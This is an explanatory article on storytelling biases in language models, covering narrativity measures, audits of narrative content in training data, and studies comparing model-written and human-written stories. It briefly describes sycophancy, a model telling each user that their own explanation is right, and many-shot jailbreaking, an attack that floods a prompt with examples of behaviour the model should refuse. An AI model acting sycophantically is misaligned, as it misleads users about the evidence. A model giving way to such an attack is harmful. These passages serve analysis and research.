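# Storytelling Biases in Language Models and How They Are Measured

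## What counts as a storytelling bias in a language model?

A storytelling bias is a language model's systematic tendency to give its output the shape of a story, or of one kind of story, where the task or the evidence does not call for it. A single melodramatic answer does not establish a bias, nor does a story written on request. Large language models write by predicting, one word or piece of a word at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers build them from very large collections of human writing, including novels, news reports, marketing copy and social media posts, and many of these texts tell stories. Researchers in literary studies and computer science have therefore asked whether models pick up storytelling habits from these texts and show them where nobody wanted a story, such as in an answer about why a business failed.

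### Narrative and narrativity

Much of the computational work on this question takes its idea of narrative from the literary scholar David Herman. *Basic Elements of Narrative* (Herman, 2009) describes four elements that together distinguish a story from other ordered accounts of events, such as recipes. First, someone tells the story on a particular occasion. Second, it presents a sequence of particular events. Third, those events disrupt the order of a real or invented world of human or human-like agents. Fourth, the story conveys what living through the events is like. In Herman's example, meteorology can explain when precipitation falls as snow, but it takes a story to convey a walk through fresh snow on one late autumn afternoon.

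Researchers who score large numbers of texts usually work with three elements: agency, event sequencing and world making. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of narrative features in persuasive arguments, credits this version to Andrew Piper and colleagues, who built it on Herman's theory. The scoring questions are quite concrete. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, ask for agency whether one or two central figures run through all the actions; a passage that jumps from one entity to the next scores low even if each of them does something. For event sequencing they ask how easily a reader could put "then" between the sentences. For world making they ask whether a reader can inhabit the scene in the mind's eye, which a barely described fairy-tale kingdom may allow. Each element receives a score from 1 to 5, and the average is the text's narrativity,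 the degree to which it reads as a story:

Narrativity = (Agency + Event sequencing + World making) / 3

The questions about agency and world still cover Herman's fourth element, felt experience. The score leaves out the occasion of telling, because it lies outside the text. But bias depends on that occasion. A score of 4.5 suits a bedtime story and would be odd in a safety notice. The score measures how much story a text contains, so a claim of bias also needs a judgement about how much story the task called for.

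Narrative can be treated as a matter of degree, although classical theorists treated it as a yes-or-no matter. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) traces the idea of a scale to work by Giora and Shen in 1994, and Abbott's (2011) handbook entry on narrativity describes it as a felt quality that may vary by degree. Herman compares the category to that of birds, in which a robin is a more typical member than an emu, but both are birds. Measurements fit this view. Liu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for stories and for explanations on the same topics. The stories averaged 4.05 for agency, 3.27 for event sequencing and 3.28 for world making, while the explanations averaged 1.78, 1.49 and 1.96. Neither group is at an end of the scale, and a yes-or-no label would hide how far apart they are. When three trained annotators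 rated 394 passages for the dataset that Liu and colleagues used, their overall scores deviated by about 0.4 of a point on average, so a small difference between two individual texts means little.

### The human taste for causal stories

Readers supply causes that a text leaves out. If one panel of a graphic novel shows two people walking along a pavement and the next shows them in a restaurant, most readers assume that they walked there. Herman takes this idea from the French critic Roland Barthes, who thought that narrative depends on confusing "after" with "because of". The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the habit a popular name, the narrative fallacy. In a passage from *The Black Swan*, reproduced in LessWrong's *narrative fallacy*, he describes people's limited ability to look at a sequence of facts without weaving an explanation into it. He grants that explanations make facts easier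 to remember, but says they do harm when they increase only the impression of understanding.

Two events together cannot be more probable than either alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because B happens whenever both happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that a plausible cause readily leads people to break this rule. In 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the probability of an event in 1983. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood with that toll. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen.

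In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks therefore explains much of the error, but evidently not all of it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who guesses at a motive makes the case more coherent but, strictly speaking, less probable. A language model can pick up this preference for coherent stories from its training text, most of which people wrote, and from the people who rate its answers.

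### One business failure, told three ways

An invented case shows where a story can outrun its evidence. Corvin Lamps, a small manufacturer, closed last year, and five facts are known:

1. In January the company appointed Ruth Olsen as director.
2. In March its largest customer, the source of 40% of its sales, did not renew its contract.
3. In May the price it paid for aluminium rose by 15%.
4. In June Olsen turned down a bank loan.
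5. In November the company closed with debts of €300,000.

The list itself is the first version. It makes no causal claim, though its order already invites one.

A neutral explanation might be: "Corvin Lamps closed in November owing €300,000. It had lost a customer that brought in 40% of its sales, and its aluminium had become 15% more expensive. Either change would normally weaken a manufacturer's finances. The director had also declined a loan in June. Nobody can tell from these facts how much each event contributed, or whether the loan would have saved the company." The third sentence draws on general knowledge about businesses, while the others use only the listed facts.

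The third version has a culprit. Its sentences stand in the left-hand column below.

| The story | Supported by the facts | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| "When Ruth Olsen took over in January, Corvin Lamps was thriving." | The appointment | That the company was thriving |
| "She neglected its most loyal customer, and in March the customer left." | The loss of the customer | The neglect, the loyalty, the link between neglect and loss |
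| "Aluminium prices rose, and her staff begged her to act." | The price rise | The begging |
| "Too proud to accept help, she refused the bank's loan." | The refusal | The motive |
| "By November her pride had destroyed the company." | The closure | The cause |

Every sentence contains something true and adds something that the facts do not support. The additions fit together, making five loosely related events look like one person's fault. Most of the distortion here comes from narrative framing, the choice of whose viewpoint, which causes and which ending organise an account of given facts.

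A model could arrive at this version through any of four tendencies, which discussions of the subject often run together.

The most obvious storytelling bias is answering in the form of a story when the task doesn't call for one. For example, a creditor asks for the likely causes of a company's troubles and receives a tale with a protagonist and a downfall. Such an answer can be entirely accurate, as in "Olsen took over in January; two months later the largest customer left; in June she refused a loan." To detect this bias, a researcher can hold the facts fixed, vary the task, and check whether the answers become more or less narrative as the task requires.

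A single answer is not enough to identify a stock plot. If a model says that a proud newcomer ruined a company, that may be true, but it is suspicious if the model tells the same story about a hundred firms whose records differ. Stock plots can also appear where a story is appropriate. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked an OpenAI model for stories from 236 countries and mostly got one plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving tradition and organising a community event.

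Suppose next that a dismissed employee tells a model that Olsen ruined the firm, and the model agrees. When a supplier blames metal prices, the same model tells him that metal prices were decisive. Researchers call this sycophancy: the model fits its answer to the user's belief, even though the facts are the same. A sycophantic answer can be a story or a single sentence.

Persuasive wording without support can also occur without a story. The sentence "Governance failure was unquestionably the decisive factor" describes no scene or sequence of events and would score low on narrativity, but it claims much more than the five facts support. To test for this tendency, researchers keep the claims constant, change the wording, and check whether readers believe the better-written version more. Because narrativity and support can vary independently, a high narrativity score alone is not evidence of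 error.

### What it would mean to inherit a habit

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but is not yet a dependable assistant. All the later stages, which turn it into one, are called post-training. They usually include preference tuning, in which human or automatic raters compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. A habit in the finished assistant may come from any stage, so the claim that models "inherit" storytelling can mean three different things.

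Suppose 30 of every 100 accounts of business failure in the pre-training text blame a single person. If about 30 of 100 comparable answers from the base model also do so, the model has reproduced the frequency in the text. If 60 do, it has exaggerated that frequency. If the base model stays at 30 but the finished assistant reaches 60, the increase came in post-training, and the pre-training text alone does not explain it.

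A model can exaggerate a preference in its training text simply because of how it is set to pick words. If 60% of the probable continuations lead to a culprit and the program always picks the most probable one, every answer has a culprit. Rettberg and Wigers similarly write that generating text from statistical probabilities drops outliers and amplifies common patterns. They also write that models "replicate and amplify" the biases of their training data, but replication and amplification require different evidence. Showing either one requires a count from the training text, which OpenAI describes only vaguely for the model they tested. Showing that a habit arose in post-training requires comparing a base model with the assistant made from it.

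### Two published hypotheses

Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture at the University of Bergen, proposed the broader of the two hypotheses. *AI STORIES* (Rettberg, 2023), the proposal for her 2024 to 2029 project funded by the European Research Council, suggests that narrative archetypes "fundamentally structure" what models produce. She distinguishes this bias in plot from the familiar bias in word association, such as a model linking nurses with women. Plots differ between cultures. In a children's classic that most Norwegians and Danes know, three robbers steal food, the townsfolk rehabilitate them, and they end up saving the town from a fire, whereas a Disney villain tends to die at the end. A model might write faultless Norwegian and still give a story the Disney ending.

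The proposal sets out two ways of testing the idea. The first is to prompt commercial models in many ways and infer narrative structures from their output. The second is to train new models on a single kind of story, such as Norwegian folktales, and have coders who do not know the project's purpose look for that kind of story's archetypes in what the models write. The second method gives more control over the cause, but it would show only that a model can absorb a plot from its training text, not that a commercial model, with its mixed data and post-training, got a particular plot that way. Rettberg and Wigers also use "archetype" very broadly, for everything in a narrative above word choice and style, from the requirement that something must happen to the wedding at the end. Finding that generated stories contain events would hardly confirm anything, so the hypothesis is worth testing mainly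 in forms that specify a plot and a body of text.

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn roles such as protagonist, antagonist and underdog, along with arcs of tension and resolution. They suggest that these patterns emerge and grow stronger as a conversation lengthens, until the model steers away from what the user wanted. The paper is a literature review and contains no new measurements. In the abstract, they describe a "statistically traceable and practically significant influence", but in the discussion they say more carefully that the evidence motivates the narrative mechanism without directly confirming it.

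The closest evidence on length in the review comes from research on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which someone fills the prompt with examples of behaviour that the model should refuse. The attack succeeds more often as the number of examples grows. But the attacker supplies the pattern, which need not be a story, so we cannot infer from this result whether ordinary conversations drift towards a story.

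Rigby and colleagues acknowledge the main rival explanation, that preference tuning changes a model so much that its habits may no longer reflect the original training text. But they weaken their own test when they discuss the finding that models play villains less convincingly than heroes. The researchers who measured this attributed it to safety training, and Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training is itself a product of human writing. If that counts as inheritance, every habit is inherited, and no comparison between training stages could count against their hypothesis.

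They say the claim about long conversations would be refuted if scores for narrative roles did not rise with the number of turns, or if users in long sessions lost sight of their original aim no more often than users in short ones. The study they sketch would compare sessions of up to 5 turns, 6 to 15, and 16 or more, while controlling for topic, user expertise and model version. Even if scores rose, the cause would be unclear, because a long conversation also gives the model more of its own earlier prose to continue. They also propose testing the effect of training text more directly, by fine-tuning one copy of a model on texts with a classic narrative arc and another on neutral texts of the same length, then comparing how the two behave on unrelated tasks.

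## How much storytelling is in the training data?

To tell whether a model reproduces or exaggerates a storytelling habit, researchers need to know how often the habit appears in its training text. Most commercial developers keep that text private, but researchers can make such a count for Dolma, an open collection of more than 3 trillion tokens of English text from web pages, news, encyclopaedias, books and social media. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, by Teagan Johnson and three colleagues (June 2026), is the first fine-grained study of narrative features in Dolma. Because Dolma is too large for people to read, the team used a series of programs, some trained on people's judgements and some on the output of other programs, so errors in one carry over to the next.

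### Teaching a program to recognise a story

The chain starts with two collections of labelled texts. *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (Antoniak, Mire and colleagues, 2023) introduced StorySeeker, a set of 502 English-language Reddit posts and comments of 100 to 500 tokens each. Under its definition, a text contains a story if it has a sequence of events involving one or more people, and two connected events are enough. For example, a dieter's mention of searching the internet without finding an answer counts as a story, but a report of ordering an Xbox and buying an adapter does not, because the two purchases do not form a meaningful sequence. The definition leaves out world making, which is rare on Reddit, so it requires less than the three-part score described earlier.

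By this definition, 47% of the texts contained a story. The two annotators' separate yes-or-no labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary readers may define a story differently. In *The Empirical Variability of Narrative Perceptions of Social Media Texts*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues asked 255 crowd workers about 502 social media texts and found that the workers' ideas of what makes a text a story varied.

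The other collection is much larger, but its labels are cruder. *NarraDetect* (Piper and Bagga, 2025) contains 13,543 five-sentence passages from 18 genres, each labelled narrative or non-narrative according to its genre. This method counts a novel's description of a landscape as narrative and a Supreme Court decision's account of a robbery as non-narrative. In the subset that people rated, 6% of the passages did not fit their genre's label.

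Detectors trained on such data can do well by picking up surface cues. Piper and Bagga gave one classifier only the parts of speech in each passage, such as noun, verb and pronoun, and trained it to disregard genre. It still reached an F1 of 0.87. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that are narrative with the share of narrative passages that are flagged, and its maximum is 1. Stories do have a typical grammar, so the cue is partly valid, but a detector could label a text with that grammar a story even if its events have little to do with each other.

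Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Antoniak and colleagues trained a classifier on an earlier collection of mostly book passages, it scored 0.93 on similar passages but only 0.65 on Reddit. A classifier trained on StorySeeker transferred better, scoring 0.81 on Reddit and 0.77 on the book collection. A web corpus contains many kinds of text that neither StorySeeker nor NarraDetect covers.

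### How the audit sampled Dolma

Johnson and colleagues drew about 17 million three-sentence passages from about 5 million documents in twelve of Dolma's sources. A classifier trained on both StorySeeker and NarraDetect scored each passage from 0 to 1, with higher scores for passages more likely to be narrative. Another program sorted the passages from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, into 24 topics so the team could keep common topics such as news from dominating the sample.

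From this pool they took 400 passages for people to rate and about 3 million, from about 785,000 documents, for programs to rate. They deliberately favoured stories in both samples by requiring 85% of the 400 passages and 75% of the large sample, called NarraDolma, to score above 0.5. The rest could have any score.

### Eleven dimensions in one short passage

Johnson and colleagues scored each passage on eleven dimensions. In one example, the speaker walks into a job interview and notices that the panel is twice the expected size. The speaker's hands start shaking, but the speaker sits down, takes a breath and somehow gets through the first question.

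Five dimensions, each rated from 1 to 5, concern agency:

- Focalisation is the degree to which readers experience events through one character's perspective. The words "immediately noticed" raise it here.
- Emotion counts feelings shown through behaviour, such as the shaking hands, although direct access to the speaker's fear would raise the score further.
- Cognition covers thoughts, reasoning and wishes. The passage offers little beyond the speaker's expectation about the panel.
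- Change of state is present because the speaker goes from overwhelmed to coping.
- Conflict includes struggles with oneself, so the speaker's nerves could count as well as an argument with the panel.

Four more ratings from 1 to 5 concern the setting, and all four are low. Concreteness fits the scale's definition of a 2 because the passage names the room and the panel without describing them. Sensory detail is limited to the shaking hands, and the passage does not depend on them. Temporal and spatial grounding are low because the scene could take place in any room at any time.

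The last two dimensions describe whether neighbouring events have a clear order in time, and whether one caused the other or made it possible. For example, walking into the room comes before noticing the panel and makes it possible. A passage's score on each dimension is the share of neighbouring pairs with that link. A causal link counts whether or not the account is true, so a high score does not show whether the explanations are supported. The team also calculated a twelfth feature, event density, the number of events per token.

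### How far the scores can be trusted

One member of the team rated all 400 passages, and others rated some of them again as a check. The team then compared three language models' labels with these ratings. No model was consistently the best, and the team chose Google's Gemma 4, which was cheap to run and openly available. Gemma labelled 5,000 passages, and the team used those labels to train NarraBERT, a pair of much smaller classifiers, which scored all 3 million passages.

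The table shows agreement at each stage. The figures for the nine agency and setting dimensions are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last two rows give F1 scores.

| Dimension | Between people | Gemma and people | NarraBERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focalisation | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Cognition | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
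| Change of state | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Concreteness | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Temporal grounding | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spatial grounding | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sensory detail | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Order in time (F1) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Causal link (F1) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

On the agency and setting scales, NarraBERT's scores differ from the human ratings by 0.57 of a point on average. That is too much for fine distinctions between two passages, but random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of documents. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as any tendency to rate recipes as too vivid that NarraBERT learned from Gemma. The human ratings also come mostly from one person, so they may reflect that person's rating habits.

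The scores for order in time are the lowest. About 95% of the neighbouring events that people labelled had a clear order. If F1 averages over both possible answers, as it does in the comparison between people, a program that always answered "in order" would score about 0.49, not far below NarraBERT's 0.58. Johnson and colleagues warn that their findings about event relations are noisier than the rest, and leave both relations out of the main comparison between sources.

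### Where the stories are

Many of the dimensions rise and fall together. The team used principal component analysis, which condenses related measurements into a few combined scores, and found three scores that account for about 72% of the variation in the ten remaining features. They call these interiority, grounded eventfulness and storyworld texture.

Interiority combines focalisation, emotion and cognition. The team's example of a very high score (+8.22) is a passage of fiction in which the narrator stands frozen in a café, holding an empty cup and listening to a man scream. Their example of a low score (−3.31) is a historian's list of conference papers. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, an online library of books, each have more than half of their documents in the top quarter for interiority, compared with the 25% expected if it were spread evenly. Web pages about social life and literature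 also exceed 25%, while Wikipedia and web pages about history, politics, and crime and law have almost no documents in the top quarter.

The same four categories score among the highest on grounded eventfulness, which combines change, conflict and frequent events with a definite time and place. One high-scoring page (+7.92) reports on a trial at Norwich Magistrates' Court, where a doorman described one woman punching another after demanding to know who had her handbag. Pages about food, fashion, art and software score low on eventfulness. Food, fashion and travel score highest on storyworld texture because they describe things readers can picture, touch or taste, while software and finance are near the bottom. Texture depends partly on sensory detail, on which NarraBERT agreed least with people, so small differences between these categories deserve little weight.

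No category ranks highest in all of eventfulness, interiority and texture. Gutenberg's books are high in interiority and texture but only moderate in eventfulness, while Reddit is high mainly in interiority. The invented story about Corvin Lamps combined dated events with a guess about the director's pride, but in this sample, a definite sequence of events and access to someone's mind tend to appear in different kinds of text. A total count of "stories" would therefore be a poor guide to how often a model was trained on text that combines the two.

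Scores also vary widely within categories, with an average spread that is 87% of the spread across the whole sample. Wikipedia is more uniform, at 68%, while literature is at 100% and Reddit at 107%. One of the least eventful passages the team quotes is a Reddit post by someone who cannot decide what subject to request from an artist. A developer who added more Reddit text to get more stories would also add many posts like this one.

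### Why the sample does not give a share of the corpus

It would be tempting to count the narrative passages in NarraDolma and report the result as Dolma's share of narrative. The sampling rules this out. Suppose that a share p of the passages in the original pool score above 0.5. Three quarters of the sample must score above 0.5, and the remaining quarter should contain such passages in the same proportion as the pool. The expected share in the sample is therefore:

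Share in sample = 0.75 + 0.25 × p

If the narrative share of the pool rises from 10% to 40%, the narrative share of the sample rises only from 77.5% to 85%, so the sample almost hides a fourfold difference in the pool. The unfiltered quarter could be used to estimate p, but the result would be the share of the pool that the first classifier flags, including all its mistakes.

The comparisons between categories are more reliable, because they show which kinds of text score higher within the sample. But the filter may still distort them. It selects a software manual's rare anecdotes more readily than its many pages of instructions, so the sampled software text is probably more narrative than software text in general.

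The audit is also limited because NarraDolma contains on average only about four passages per document, or roughly a dozen sentences. These passages can show that someone is in conflict or undergoing a change, but they rarely show how the account ends or whom it blames. The audit therefore cannot test for a stock plot by measuring, for example, how many accounts of business failure in the training text blame one person. That would require collecting whole accounts and coding who or what each one blames.

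### From training text to behaviour

Even a perfect count would not show that a model behaves like its training text, because a model may learn a pattern without using it in its answers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lack of creativity in model-written stories may be related to both the mix of training text and preference tuning. They did not test this, and they say they establish no direct causal link between narrative in the data and model behavior.

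Johnson and colleagues leave experiments that vary the narrative content of pre-training to future work, and propose using an existing method, RegMix, to run them. In RegMix, researchers train many small models on different mixtures of text, then use regression to predict how a model trained on an untried mixture would perform. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, also list the effect of pre-training on narrative as a subject researchers should investigate next.

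A test of storytelling bias could use the same approach to vary the share of high-interiority text and then measure how narrative each model's explanations are. The researchers would have to choose texts by their scores rather than by source, because Reddit and literature are both so varied. They would also have to keep the topics constant. Otherwise, training data with more narrative text might also contain more about relationships and less about software, and either difference could explain the model's answers.

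So far, the more direct evidence comes from inside finished models. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu and colleagues used NarraDetect to find 1,211 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.1% of those available, that are more active when the text is more narrative. Switching these features off (ablation) made the model worse at predicting the next token, and the loss tended to be larger on more narrative text. The correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.04 when they switched off equally large random sets of features. The ablation also made the model's own writing less narrative. They used the base model, so these features formed before any preference tuning. But they didn't vary the training text, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on half as many stories would write differently.

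## How do stories written by models differ from stories written by people?

Researchers have to show that models have a storytelling habit before they can trace it to training. Fiction is convenient for finding stock plots and similar habits because researchers can compare a model's story with a person's.

### How StoryScope compares stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Five newer models were then given every prompt and asked to write a story: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They refused 24 times, leaving 61,608 stories, including the originals, with an average length of 4,753 words.

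The team did not list in advance the differences it expected. Instead, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to find them in a separate set of 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts:

1. GPT-5.1 turned each story into an outline under ten headings, such as characters, plot, time and perspective. The outline keeps what happens and how the story is organised, but drops most of the wording.
2. It compared the six outlines for each prompt, without being told who had written which, and noted differences that kept coming up.
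3. It turned these notes into questions with fixed answers, such as "How often does the narrative jump across time?", answered from 1 to 5.

Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash then answered all 304 for every story in the collection. Each question is one "feature" of a story.

Russell and colleagues tested whether narrative choices alone reveal that a model wrote a story. They removed 47 features that depend on style and trained a classifier on the remaining 257. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% on 8,262 stories from prompts it had not seen.

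Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here human and model. The classifier's F1 was 0.886 for human stories, which implies about 0.978 for model stories:

Macro-F1 = (0.886 + 0.978) / 2 = 0.932

Giving both classes equal weight matters because five out of six stories came from models. A program that labelled every story "model" would be right 83.3% of the time. Its F1 would be 91% for model stories and 0% for human ones, so its macro-F1 would be about 45%.

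Three programs that the team trained on the full text detected machine-written stories better than the narrative features did, scoring above 99%. Binoculars, a ready-made detector not trained on these stories, scored only 55.9%. Adding the style features to the narrative ones raised the classifier's score to 96.0%. But the narrative differences are harder to edit out. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwrought prose and similar faults, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

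The same features also help tell the models apart. With six possible authors, the macro-F1 was 68.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Most errors confused one model with another, especially Gemini with DeepSeek. Claude's stories escalated less than the others. GPT used gossip to move the plot along in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources.

### Stated themes, single plots and orderly time

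The table gives some of the features that separate the two groups most reliably. The figures for models are averages across all five.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
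| The protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Characters' emotions appear mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Continuity of the main causal chain (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Jumps in time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Flashbacks and flash-forwards (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |

Stories written by models tend to have one plot, a protagonist who resolves it, and a narrator who explains its meaning. When a character is afraid, these stories are likely to describe a tight chest or a cold sweat, while human authors more often just name the feeling. Human authors are also about twice as likely to mention a real book or author (47% versus 24%).

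These are differences of degree. More than half of the human stories also had no subplots, and about half had narrators who commented on the theme. The difference in time structure is especially small, at a little over a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so linearity doesn't cleanly separate model stories from human ones. The classifier does well because it combines many modest differences. When Russell and colleagues trained it on one group of features at a time, it did best with the features that describe characters, reaching 80.2%.

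Several of these tendencies also appear in the version of the Corvin Lamps story in which Ruth Olsen's pride destroyed the company. That version has a protagonist whose choices decide everything, an unbroken chain of causes and a moral. But a tidy plot in fiction has no facts to distort, so these results cannot show that models would treat a real bankruptcy the same way.

### How unusual is each story?

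Russell and colleagues also calculated a rarity score. They treated a story's answers as coordinates, so that stories with similar answers lie close together, and measured each test story's average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours among the stories used to build the classifier. They then converted the distance into a percentile. A score of 0.71 means that the story's average distance is greater than that of 71% of the stories used for comparison.

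Human stories had a mean score of 0.71 and model stories 0.49. The human story was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But the groups overlap considerably. The rarest 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models, although there were five times as many model stories overall.

That imbalance also affects the score, because the comparison set contains five model stories for every human one, which gives a story that resembles the models' work more potential neighbours. A separate measurement avoids this by comparing each source only with itself. Human stories were on average 33.2 units from the centre of their own group, compared with 27.4 for the models. But the human stories come from many authors, while each model is in effect one author, so some extra variety among the human stories is expected.

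Russell and colleagues use rarity as a stand-in for originality. It is a rough one, because an incoherent story could also be rare.

### What the prompts and the scoring may have added

The human authors never saw the prompts. Gemini inferred each one from a finished story, and a brief prompt leaves out most of a story. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Payam, 2026) reanalysed the collection and found that the prompts averaged about 84 words, excluding the instruction on length, while the human stories averaged 6,403. An author's subplots, flashbacks and references to other books will often be missing from the prompt, and a model that follows the prompt closely may not add its own.

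The prompts may also have encouraged models to state their themes. Russell and colleagues told Gemini to preserve the story's key characters, setting and "thematic direction". Telling a model that a story is about forgiveness could lead it to mention forgiveness, and the original author had no such instruction. The human stories had also been published, while the models' stories were single attempts.

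Differences in length do not explain why the classifier can tell human and model stories apart. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote only about 3,000 words per story on average, roughly half as many as the human authors, but the classifier scored the same 93.2% when Russell and colleagues matched human and model stories for length. That check covered the classifier as a whole, so the gap in subplots might still be smaller among stories of equal length, since a shorter story has less room for them. Copying from famous stories is a less serious concern. The team flagged only 0.7% of the model stories as high-risk for memorisation, and leaving out the affected prompts made almost no difference.

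Another weakness is that models both proposed the features and scored them. Gemini 3 Flash even scored its own stories. If Gemini tends to rate model-written prose as more explicit than a human reader would, the classifier could learn that tendency and still classify stories accurately.

Russell and colleagues checked Gemini's scoring in two ways. They had it repeat the task five times, and its answers were much the same each time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.90). They also asked two people to answer 240 questions about 12 stories. On these stories, Gemini agreed with each person (Cohen's kappa 0.91 and 0.77, an average of 0.84) at least as closely as the two people agreed with each other (0.74). However, 12 stories are a very small sample of the 61,608, and Gemini's consistency across repeated runs doesn't show that its answers were correct.

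Payam obtained much weaker agreement. He coded 14 of the features in 200 of the model stories and compared his answers with Gemini's. They matched in 85.5% of cases on whether the narration was in the first, second or third person, but in only 62% on jumps in time, 34.5% on how fully the ending closes the story and 29% on how explicit the causal links are. They matched in 2.5% of cases on the types of relationship present, where the whole list had to be identical. Payam started from labels drafted with AI and reviewed them alone, so his answers are not a gold standard either. This disagreement doesn't undermine the classifier's success, but it makes the size of any one gap in the table much less certain, particularly for features related to tidiness.

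### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers gave the model much more freedom. In January 2025 they sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality for each country, and collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. They added "potential" because in early tests without it the model often summarised existing novels.

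In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. The town has a problem, such as a drought or a developer with plans for the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers, and she stays. The titles of 23 of the 50 American stories begin with "The Last Train". In the typical Norwegian story, a girl in a village by a fjord meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she brings the village together to restore the balance. Twenty of the Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Other models repeatedly write about lighthouses.

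The generated stories use Norwegian names and scenery, but Rettberg and Wigers point out that their plot is almost the opposite of Norway's best-known folktales. In those, the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom, rather than going back to revive the village. The generated stories lean towards reconciliation even when they are set close to a real war. Israeli and Palestinian protagonists respond to conflict with festivals, murals and stories about their heritage, although the conflict is not fully resolved in any of the generated stories.

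The evidence for a single worldwide plot is less systematic than the size of the collection suggests. Rettberg and Wigers ran word counts on all the stories, but they identified the plot by reading. They read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely, sampled stories from many other countries, and found that the content repeated itself after about ten stories from each. They did not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot, or collect stories written by people from the same prompt. People's stories can also be very repetitive. The researchers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American producer of sentimental television films, in which 40% of the protagonists return to the small town where they grew up.

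Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. A request for a "Norwegian story" puts nationality first, and a writer who knows nothing else about the assignment may well write about villages and traditions. They also generated 50 stories with no nationality, and comparing these with the rest would be one way to test this. Raipola, Mäkelä and colleagues released a dataset in April 2026 that offers another. They gave four commercial models the sentence "Someone makes a mistake" and asked for a compelling story, a story, or about 250 words on the subject. If the models also write stories in response to the last request, the word "story" cannot be the reason they do so.

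StoryScope offers some support for Rettberg and Wigers, since it found a related tendency with very different prompts and newer models. Its model-written stories ended in understanding or acceptance more often than the human-written ones. But it does not confirm the plot in which characters return to a village, because its detailed premises gave the models little occasion to use it.

### What models choose when they don't have to write

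A thin plot in a finished story might mean that the model could not construct a better one, or that it put its effort into something else. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate preference from ability by asking models to choose the elements of a story without writing it, since picking a plot twist from a list takes no more skill than picking a gloomy tone.

They wrote 200 constraints of 15 to 20 words each, 50 for each of four elements: event, style, character and setting. In one event constraint, a character overhears a conversation and realises that a loved one has led a secret life. In the main version of the task, a model saw all 200 constraints in random order, without the names of the elements, and chose 20. It also had to justify each choice and explain how the choices fitted together. Six models did this with instructions that were neutral, stressed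 quality or stressed creativity. Including several other versions of the task, the experiment had 8,820 runs.

The models chose style constraints 1.67 times as often as event constraints. They chose character and setting constraints only slightly more often than event constraints, at 1.10 and 1.05 times the rate. Out of 20 choices, about seven would be style and four or five would be each of the other types, compared with five each by chance. The preference for style hardly changed with the instructions. When asked to be creative, the models chose 19% fewer event constraints and 29% fewer character constraints than under the neutral instruction.

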